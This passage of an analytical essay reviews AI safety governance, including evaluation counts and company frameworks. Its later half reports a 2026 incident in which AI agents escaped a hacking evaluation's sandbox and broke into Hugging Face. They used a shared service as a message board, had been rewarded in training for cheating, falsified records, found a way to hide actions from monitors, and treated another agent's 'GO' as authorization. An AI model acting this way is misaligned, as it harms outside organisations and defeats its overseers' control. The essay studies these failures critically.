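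The code also covers the developer's own organization. Signatories must decide who is responsible for overseeing and managing systemic risk, and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The resource requirement is very close to "safety team resources" on the 2022 list. Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

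This part of the code most likely comes from banking. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, told bank supervisors to look for four signs of a sound risk culture: tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives. The code includes all four in much the same words. The drafters could also have read Hendrycks or Leveson, but the banking guidance is enough to explain this part of the code.

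These are the most explicit official duties on safety culture that developers of advanced AI have accepted, but they are hard to enforce. The code requires "appropriate" resources but sets no minimum, whereas the 2023 overview gives a figure of 30 per cent of research scientists. A regulator can ask for something more definite in a staff survey, although employees who fear retaliation may not trust a promise of anonymity.

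The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later. A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2023 overview's remedy for racing requires duties that apply to every developer. The Act's duties apply to all developers that offer such a model in the EU, but not to those that stay out of the European market.

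### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews existing research for governments and sets no rules. Its more than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks are effects on jobs and human autonomy. On autonomy, the experts discuss evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people too ready to accept its answers. The 2023 overview used the term "enfeeblement" for a more extreme version of this.

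Like NIST, Bengio and his colleagues warn that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict what happens in use. They treat racing as an obstacle to managing risk, because fast development pressures companies to prioritize speed. The 2023 overview had instead counted racing and organizational failings as categories of risk. Bengio almost certainly knew that scheme from Hendrycks's textbook, which he had recommended, but he and his colleagues organized their report differently.

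A government may try to slow the race if it sees racing as a risk in its own right, but if it sees racing as an obstacle to risk management, it may instead try to improve how companies manage risk while the race continues.

### One word with several meanings

The word "systemic" is now used in at least five ways in this field, and each would lead to a different approach to reducing the danger of AI-assisted hacking.

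| Where | What "systemic" refers to | What it would mean for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021–2022 | Research that makes the setting around AI systems safer | Using machine learning to defend computer networks |
| DeepMind's 2023 framework | Evaluating effects on institutions, the economy, society and nature | Tracking whether attacks rise as people adopt AI |
| British grants | Protecting the social systems and infrastructure that use AI | Helping hospitals to withstand attacks |
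| EU law | Large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Testing how much a model helps attackers |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Effects of widespread AI use on jobs and autonomy | Nothing, because hacking counts as malicious use |

Regulators used the word "systemic" long before any of these documents. The EU set up a European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 required very large online platforms to assess "systemic risks" such as harm to elections and fundamental rights. Both were precedents in EU law for the AI Act.

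The British use is the closest to the 2021 idea of systemic safety and may have been borrowed from it, since both aim to make an AI system's surroundings safer. But Shahar Avin, one of the two people the government chose to lead the grants programme, came from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk and had its own approach. In 2018 he and several colleagues proposed classifying global catastrophes partly by the critical systems they would damage, such as food supply. With that background, he could easily have arrived at a programme to protect critical systems from AI without reading *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

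The shared word is therefore poor evidence of a common origin, and the British and EU definitions differ even on whether the risk comes from a model's capabilities.

### Should the institutes concentrate on security?

Government institutes have a few hundred staff at most, so they cannot study everything. The best reason for them to concentrate on security and dangerous capabilities is that they can do work there that nobody else can. Intelligence agencies know which weapons information is secret and how hostile states attack computer networks. A university cannot test a model against that knowledge, and a company would have to rely on the government for it. A developer can also act on the results immediately, by delaying a release or adding safeguards if a model helps attackers. Effects on employment may take years to appear, and labour ministries already have economists to study them.

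The British government also says that tackling security risks will build public trust and so help people adopt AI. This claim is more doubtful, because a patient may care more about whether the hospital's chatbot gives good advice than whether a model can help a terrorist, and a security test doesn't measure the quality of advice.

If government institutes leave the study of AI's effects on society to others, much of it may not happen. DeepMind's researchers looked mainly to governments and civic groups to do this work, and a company has little reason to pay for research that might show its product is harmful. Universities can do some of it, but they seldom have access to usage data or unreleased models. An institute that already negotiates access for security tests could ask for data on ordinary use at the same time.

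Security also depends on people. Whether a stolen password shuts down a power station depends on its staff, its backups and how quickly someone notices. An institute that tested only the model would know how capable an attacker might become but not how much damage the attacker could do. The British Challenge Fund's themes partly reflect this by including failures in critical services.

It therefore makes sense for specialists with clearances and early access to models to concentrate on security. But that is not a good reason to stop collecting information about society, because researchers need measurements from before a change to tell what the change did. If nobody records how nurses make decisions until every hospital has an AI assistant, researchers won't be able to compare decisions before and after, even with more funding later.

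## Counts of what safety evaluations measure

Proposals from laboratories and governments show what people wanted to evaluate, but finding out whether practice changed requires counting the evaluations that people designed, ran or reported. Several teams have made such counts since 2023. Tests of a model apart from its users dominate most of the counts, but the teams counted such different things that their figures can't be combined into a trend.

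### The 2023 baseline

DeepMind researchers made two of these counts. Their 2023 paper on the three layers of evaluation (a model's capabilities, people's interaction with it, and its effects on society) included a survey of every evaluation that the authors and reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. For the more systematic search in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues used academic databases and policy organizations' websites, read the technical documents of leading models, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form. They included only English-language publications from between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 that reported results for a generative AI system.

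Rauh and colleagues found more than 200 evaluations and labelled each by layer, kind of harm and type of output. In both surveys, most evaluations were at the capability layer, and few studied users or society. Such studies were more common for environmental and economic harms and for threats to human autonomy, which are hard to assess from a model's output alone.

The coverage of harms was also uneven. Ninety-five evaluations covered stereotyping and toxic content, while few covered malicious use, human autonomy, or socioeconomic and environmental harm. Three-quarters of the evaluations in the earlier survey tested text. Both surveys found four evaluations of audio and none of video, although systems could already produce convincing speech and music.

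Even the best-covered area was narrow. Of the 95 evaluations, 23 per cent measured bias by how strongly a model linked men and women with particular jobs. Rauh and colleagues trace this method to Winogender and WinoBias, two tests of whether a program can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers adopted them as general tests of bias, and researchers later applied the same idea to image generators. Counting evaluations can make a field look more varied than it is, because some of them reuse the same idea.

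The two surveys also show that a change of method can easily look like a trend. Gender and occupation were the subject of 17 per cent of the 83 evaluations of representation harms in the earlier survey, and 23 per cent in the later one. The cut-off dates are only about two months apart, so the rise probably reflects the later survey's wider search more than any change in what researchers were studying.

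### Later counts

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, started from Leveson's principle that safety emerges from a whole system, and asked which parts of a system researchers measure. They collected 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics. Of these measures, 57.3 per cent targeted the model, 42.6 per cent its output, and 25.4 per cent users' interaction with the output; a measure could count in more than one category. The database search stopped at August 2023, so the review covers much the same period as DeepMind's surveys.

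A quarter is a respectable share for human interaction, but much of it comes from one topic. Of the 201 interaction measures, 81 were about trust, for example how far users said they trusted a system. Without the 84 trust measures, the share falls to

$$\frac{201 - 81}{791 - 84} \approx 17\%$$

Rismani and colleagues also found that few measures covered interactions between parts of a system, and that researchers often gave no guidance on what score should lead someone to change a design or stop a deployment.

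Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 68 per cent of them, each test consists of one message and the model's reply, and 81 per cent test only for kinds of harm that researchers had already identified. In 79 per cent, the main result is a pass or failure rate. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those justify the distinction.

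One benchmark they criticise is HarmBench, because it combines very different harms into a single attack success rate. Its first author, Mantas Mazeika, also co-wrote *X-Risk Analysis*. Building a test for models is consistent with believing that safety depends on organizations, but it means that even people behind the 2022 framing contributed to the kind of evaluation that was already most common.

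Yu and colleagues suggest making benchmark scores more informative by taking account of how often people make each kind of request:

$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

They tried this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of real chatbot conversations to estimate prevalence. The model refused 97.8 per cent of the test's self-harm requests and 84.8 per cent of its requests for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on the latter. But requests for sexual content were also far more common. The formula gives about 11 exposures per million messages for self-harm and 9,000 per million for sexual content, a difference of roughly 800 times. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

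Weighting benchmark results by each model's number of users brings them closer to real use without studying any users, but it mixes a model's quality with its popularity. In a trial on conversations about teenage suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses in 12.5 per cent of cases. Yu and colleagues estimated a potential burden of harm about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59 per cent of the relevant users and Claude had 3 per cent. That estimate would be useful to a health ministry deciding which company to call first, but not to a parent choosing a chatbot.

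The number of core safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, grew from two in 2023 to 40 by early 2026, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Of these, 34 run in a sandbox, an artificial environment isolated from real systems. None systematically measures how an agent's safety declines over a long interaction, and nobody has checked the results against incidents in real deployments. Most of these benchmarks test more of the system than a single chat message would, because an agent has tools and sometimes a memory, but they leave out the people who would supervise it.

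The shortage of tests for images and video may have eased since 2023, but public documents show only uneven progress. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, audits the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Of the systems that had a model or system card (a developer's published description of a model and its tests), only OpenAI's Sora models had sections explicitly about child safety and child sexual abuse material. Midjourney and several other popular products had no card. Their developers may have run tests without publishing them.

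### What developers report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 of developers' model release reports from 0 to 3 on how much detail each gave about seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of content moderators. They also scored 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

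Some of that gap comes from how the researchers collected their sources. They gave a release report a zero for privacy if it ignored privacy, but they included an outside paper only if it evaluated at least one of the subjects. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that useful outside work exists than that outsiders are three times as thorough.

The changes over time are more informative because they compare developers' reports with earlier ones. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Reporting on bias also declined, but less steadily, dropping from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025 before rising to 1.09 in the next quarter. Each of these quarters included only four to 22 models, so one company's habits can move the average considerably.

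Reuel and colleagues left out evaluations of effects on people and society because these effects depend on where and how someone deploys a model. Their energy and bias scores mostly belong to DeepMind's capability layer, so a decline in those scores doesn't show that human-interaction or systemic-impact evaluation declined.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected generative AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. The companies concentrated increasingly on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

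Those percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, including papers that only try to make models more capable, so they reflect less badly on safety research than they seem to. Strauss and colleagues also identified the high-risk areas by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so their counts would miss a paper on persuasion that used a different word for it. The counts would also miss internal monitoring that a company never published.

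### Why the figures don't make a trend

| Count | What the researchers counted | Period | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauh and colleagues | Evaluations applied to generative AI | 2018–2023 | Any change since 2023 |
| Rismani and colleagues | Measures in AI ethics papers | Mostly 2017–2023 | Any change since 2023 |
| Yu and colleagues | Safety benchmarks | Review from 2026 | Growth in studies of users |
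| Reuel and colleagues | Reports on seven social subjects | 2018–2025 | Effects on people and society |
| Strauss and colleagues | Research papers from 11 institutions | 2020–March 2025 | Unpublished company work |

Comparing the 25.4 per cent for interaction measures in one review with the 68 per cent for single-message benchmarks in another does not show that anything changed, because a review of benchmarks leaves out almost all experiments with people, however many there are.

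The unit of counting also affects the results. DeepMind's surveys count a popular test once, even if fifty companies use it, whereas a count of system cards would record it fifty times. A change in practice could therefore greatly alter one figure without affecting the other.

Researchers also have to decide which evaluations count as studies of human interaction. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that people in safety tests often serve only as judges of a model's output. For example, Google asked experts whether Gemini could accurately answer 50 hostile questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The experts' judgements measured the model's knowledge, which is a capability. A study of human interaction would have tested what people could do with the answers. Counting every test with human participants would therefore greatly overstate the number of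 such studies.

Even if the 2023 survey were repeated perfectly, comparing only shares could mislead. Suppose 20 out of 200 evaluations involved users, and three years later 120 out of 2,000 did. The share would have fallen from 10 to 6 per cent while the number of user studies grew sixfold.

There is certainly more research on users than there was at the time of the 2023 surveys, since NIST's field tests, the British institute's persuasion experiments and Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude all began later. Automated tests have also multiplied, as the agent benchmarks show, so the evidence supports an increase in human-interaction evaluation but does not establish that its share has grown. There is even less evidence on systemic impact, because none of the later counts includes it as a category.

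### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

A company's safety framework is better evidence of which evaluations matter to it, because the framework specifies which results can stop a release. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the published versions of such frameworks from twelve developers, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They share a basic design in which the developer defines a dangerous level of capability, promises to test whether a model has reached it, and states what will happen if it has.

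Organizational matters are secondary in the commitments. Zhu sorts them into nine categories, six of which concern evidence about a model: what the company tests, when, by what method, with what outside involvement, what it publishes, and what it must do in response to a result. The other three are governance, security and mitigation. Internal reporting, staffing and audits can affect how well a company carries out the process, but a capability result triggers it. A company with this design could lose half its safety team without having any more reason under its thresholds to delay a model.

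The result of a capability test depends on the people running it, so the two cannot really be separated. Suppose ten models have a dangerous ability. A team with enough time and computing power finds it 90 per cent of the time, and a rushed team finds it half the time. Under the same threshold, the well-resourced team would wrongly clear one model on average, and the rushed team five. Under the 2022 framing, the rush would count as part of the hazard. A framework can account for the rush only if it also sets conditions for the testing, such as a minimum time or a reviewer who doesn't report to the product team.

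Readers of evaluation reports often can't tell what kind of team did the testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined 20 reports on evaluations of advanced systems by developers and outside organizations. Only seven specified the evaluators' resources, such as model access, computing power and time. Four stated whether the report had gone through peer review or another quality check.

Companies also change their frameworks, sometimes without telling readers what has changed. Zhu followed 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For 64 per cent of the material changes, a reader could not have learned from the company's account both that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30 per cent, the company didn't mention even the general kind of commitment affected. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75 per cent weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were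 less open about these than about improvements.

The exact figures warrant caution. Zhu counted a commitment as weaker when it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and no second person independently checked the results. The main figure also leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published the full text with every change marked. Publishing revisions this way is a good model for other companies, though readers still have to work out which changes matter.

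The direction of the changes matters more here than the precise share. If companies had adopted the 2022 view, their frameworks might have gained conditions about staffing, independence or the handling of internal warnings. Zhu's overall figures combine governance with everything else, so we can't tell from them whether this happened. They do show that a commitment in one version is weak evidence of practice two versions later.

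### Grading the developers

Outside organizations have tried to assess developers as a whole. The best-known example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies using public information and information the companies supplied, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The six categories were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

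Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, according to *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun. No company earned an A in any category. The institute also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or abandoned their internal "red lines", the risk levels at which they had said they would halt development. It warned that this could push other companies to lower their standards too, which applies the 2023 overview's argument about racing to safety policies.

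Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. The objection has some force, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. Controls that make sense for a company running its own service may therefore be impossible for Mistral. But that is also a reason for more care before release, and Mistral didn't explain in its objection what it does instead.

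More seriously, the grades mix safety with openness. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and all three got an F. They may be careless, or they may have safeguards that the graders didn't know about. The institute can reasonably mark a company down for not answering, since outsiders have no other way to hold it to account, but customers should not read the F as a measure of how often the product causes harm.

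The index is also a limited guide to safety culture. Governance and accountability is one of its six categories, and companies can get the same overall grade for very different reasons. The graders can see whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy, but not whether an engineer with doubts would dare to use it. They would need confidential interviews to find that out, or the kind of staff survey that the European code of practice suggests.

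Other assessments are narrower and easier to check. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers against 65 criteria, in what Zhu considers the most thorough assessment of company frameworks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators of what developers disclose. Anyone who doubts a score can check whether the document contains the item. The drawback is that a company can score well by writing good documents.

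### Convenience and self-interest

Practical and ethical constraints could explain why capability tests dominate. A company can run an automated test on every version of a model, compare the results and act on them before anyone is hurt. Studies of users take longer and are harder to repeat, and systemic effects may not exist until after release. Rauh and colleagues add that outsiders can query most models through a public interface but seldom have access to training data or filters. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) explains that researchers could have to expose participants to manipulation to study how a chatbot might manipulate people.

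The best evidence for this explanation is that universities, which don't sell chatbots, show the same pattern. Only 6 per cent of their generative AI papers were about the high-risk areas that Strauss and colleagues searched for. The measures that Rismani and colleagues found in academic papers also focused mainly on models and outputs. Researchers in both companies and universities seem to prefer what they can measure easily and publish soon.

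The less innocent explanation is that capability tests suit developers. A company decides when to run them and which results to publish, and it can usually improve a bad score with more training. Evidence that a product makes its users dependent or misinformed is more damaging, because fixing the problem may mean changing the product in ways that make people use it less. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that social evaluations run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

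Environmental reporting is the clearest case for this view. Companies know roughly how much energy they use for training and can measure it before release, yet reporting has collapsed. Difficulty cannot explain that, but fear of bad publicity or secrecy might, since energy use can reveal how much computing power went into a model. Another of the ten people whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies would rather not report on.

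The subjects of companies' papers suggest the same thing. Across generative AI, the universities published about 2.3 papers for each company paper. The ratio was around six to one on misinformation and on medical uses, but nearly even, at 28 to 24, on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors. Paying customers notice when a model invents facts, so companies have a commercial reason to study this. The numbers are small, but a simple preference for easy measurements would not produce such different ratios.

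Strauss and colleagues also blame concern about existential risk, which they think led researchers to see the model as the source of danger. This is true of some work in that tradition but unfair to the 2022 framing, which came from the same concern and covered much more than the model.

Convenience therefore explains most of the imbalance between the layers, while self-interest explains more of what developers choose to report from what they can already measure. Money for better methods would help with studies of users and society, where even willing researchers have few tools. It would do little for reporting on energy use, but developers already have that figure and could be required to disclose it in their next release report.

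## What the 2026 incident reports examined

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a capability evaluation to measure how well its models could hack. Some of the AI agents taking the test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a joint report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). With these reports, readers can check whether investigators found the kinds of factor that Hendrycks and Mazeika listed in 2022, and whether they drew on the 2022 framing to find them.

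### The breach and the warnings before it

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to break in through that weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off safeguards that it applies to its public products. OpenAI meant to isolate each agent from the internet and the other agents, but all the agents could reach Artifactory, an internal service for installing software.

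In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents were also reaching the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity around then. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

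On 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the route they had used, withdrew a login that many agents shared, rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

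This sequence is good evidence for the 2022 preference for contributing factors. The July repair mainly addressed one flaw in Artifactory, and agents got around it within two days. The repair did not change the conditions that had led them to look for a flaw, including tasks they could not solve and very large budgets for attempting them. The responders also took a more general precaution by restricting what agents could ask the service to do.

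### How the test shaped the models' behaviour

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward. Such behaviour became more common as training went on.

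The design of the test contributed too. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one of the other 700:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The factor of 47 doesn't separate the difficulty of a task from the time an agent spent on it. Agents with hard tasks worked longer, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way. That is more than the 22 per cent that no model had solved, perhaps because models sometimes got the right answer by an unintended route.

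After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software of ChatGPT, the company's consumer product. This is the clearest support in the reports for treating safety as a property of a whole system, since the attack rate changed so much when OpenAI changed what surrounded the model. It would be worth having someone outside OpenAI repeat the measurements, because the result also reassures the company's customers and OpenAI called similar measurements with its coding product preliminary.

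### What the agents did together

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents divided up the work, assigned tasks to one another, and handed over notes when their time ran out. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances on the test.

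Testing agents one at a time would probably have missed this. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, and OpenAI launches 20,000 agents together. The chance that at least one of them starts a board is

$$1 - 0.9999^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86$$

With invented numbers for illustration, testing 1,000 agents separately would give OpenAI only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing even one attempt. The tests also wouldn't show what happens once other agents find the board. In the actual incident, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single agent started the main board. Of 533 agents already active there before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

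In one exchange, the group weakened an agent's restraint. The agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, noted that this was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization and carried on. A few agents refused to take part and left, but the attack didn't depend on them.

The two investigations disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn how the test was scored. They had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, scoring led by about 60 to 30.

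The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop the many agents that already had them. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into another company did not raise the agents' scores.

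### Monitoring and the decision to continue

OpenAI already used AI monitors to read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but flattering, because OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what the agents had done. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood reported in October that a separate pilot review had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

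The alert of 27 June worked, and the responders traced it to the right evaluation, but the run continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. One team had seen the message board in May and the on-call responders had seen it in June, but in early July the leaders in charge of the response still didn't know about it or understand its importance.

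OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity when the most severe alerts sound, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as the 2023 overview recommended for decisions about training. OpenAI is also defining more clearly who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The report is least informative about why people made their decisions. OpenAI's account of 27 June gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. The staff may have been under pressure to finish the run, or they may have thought a hacking test was supposed to produce hacking. Relaxing a deadline would help in the first case but not the second. OpenAI says it is reviewing its processes separately.

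### Root causes and borrowed vocabulary

OpenAI's technical report mixes the two ways of explaining an accident. It attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In the next paragraph, OpenAI says it aims to understand "the root cause". The shorter summary refers to contributing factors and adds two about the company itself, the missing safeguards in its internal evaluations and its weak handling of early warnings.

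The same combination had appeared in May, when persistent agents with tasks they couldn't complete began leaving messages for one another. Leaders may not have expected it in July, but part of their company had already seen it, so "rare and unexpected" is hard to accept as a description of the whole episode.

Wijk and colleagues answer seven questions agreed with OpenAI about the agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation, including whether the nature of the test contributed. They don't look for a root cause. Commentators have focused on other issues. For example, IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concentrates on gaps in monitoring and governance, an understandable focus for a security consultancy whose clients manage both.

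The reports cover many of the factors on the 2022 list, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Factor on the 2022 list | Evidence from the OpenAI case |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during the evaluation |
| Least privilege | Many agents shared one login until July |
| Layers of defence | One shared service gave agents a way round their isolation |
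| Alarm fatigue | Staff investigated the June alert, so they didn't simply ignore it |
| Safety culture | Warnings from May and June didn't reach leaders, but it is unclear whether staff felt able to insist |
| Productivity and competition pressure | Unknown without the reasons for continuing in June and restarting in July |

This match is weak evidence that the 2022 framing influenced anyone. OpenAI's summary doesn't mention Hendrycks or the 2022 papers. The technical report calls least privilege one of the "core security fundamentals", and any security engineer would agree. OpenAI links to its own earlier research and to work by Britain's AI Security Institute for background on reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. The company could have reached all its conclusions from computer security and its own experience.

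The framing also did not predict the breach. Its list includes culture, staffing, pressure, monitoring and design, so it will match something in almost any accident. To test it properly, an auditor would have to score several laboratories on the list in advance and then check whether those with low scores had more incidents. Studying evaluations that ended safely would also help, because many of them probably had missing monitors and unsolvable tasks too.

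### What the outside investigators could examine

The agreement between OpenAI and the outside investigators excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI responded. Independent evidence is therefore strongest on what the agents did, and there is almost none about OpenAI's own conduct. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of the warnings it ignored and the decision to restart. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing embarrassing facts, but it also chose which decisions to explain.

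OpenAI also set the period under review, which Fortune (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI also asked them to consider whether ExploitGym contributed. This was a reasonable question with an informative answer, but it draws attention to the benchmark, whereas the excluded questions would have drawn attention to OpenAI.

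The investigators had unusually good, though limited, access. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions.

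The records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and interpreted the agents' behaviour too charitably. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records, apparently as experiments. The broad account is still fairly reliable because the messages, the records and Hugging Face's findings are consistent with each other, but the finer claims about motive are less reliable.

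Air accident investigators in many countries can demand records and question staff without the airline's consent. An AI investigator with similar powers could ask the on-call staff what they knew on 27 June and whether anyone was waiting for the results. Their answers would provide evidence on the organizational half of the 2022 list. Investigators who work at a company's invitation can get that evidence only if the company lets them.

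### Other companies and late warnings

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models reached real organizations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A misconfigured test is a more ordinary failure than the unknown software flaws at OpenAI, and a check beforehand might have caught it. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the research model's training can't be the whole explanation.

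Some tests also involve outside organizations. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said incidents involving the AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security contractor, were separate from the Hugging Face breach. When several developers use one contractor, a mistake in its test network can expose all their models at once. Counting the results as independent failures would then exaggerate how many laboratories had poor procedures of their own and hide the quickest remedy, which is to repair the contractor's network. The developers would still share some responsibility, because each could have checked where its models were running.

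Nobody can calculate incident rates or rank the companies from these cases without knowing how many evaluations each company ran and how carefully it searched its records.

Late detection was a bigger problem in the Hugging Face case than late notification. Hugging Face detected the break-in and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its agents until 20 July. It told Hugging Face that day, and OpenAI (2026) made the company's role public on 21 July.

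The Straits Times reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The activity could be minor, so that number is not a count of break-ins. But OpenAI found these cases during a review that began after July, so some organizations may have waited a long time to learn that they should check their systems. The 2022 list includes monitoring but has no separate entry for telling outsiders, who can't limit the damage from an accident they don't know about.

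### Do the pauses count against the racing argument?

The 2023 overview argued that competition pushes developers to put speed before safety. After the breach, OpenAI slowed down several times. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI cited the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

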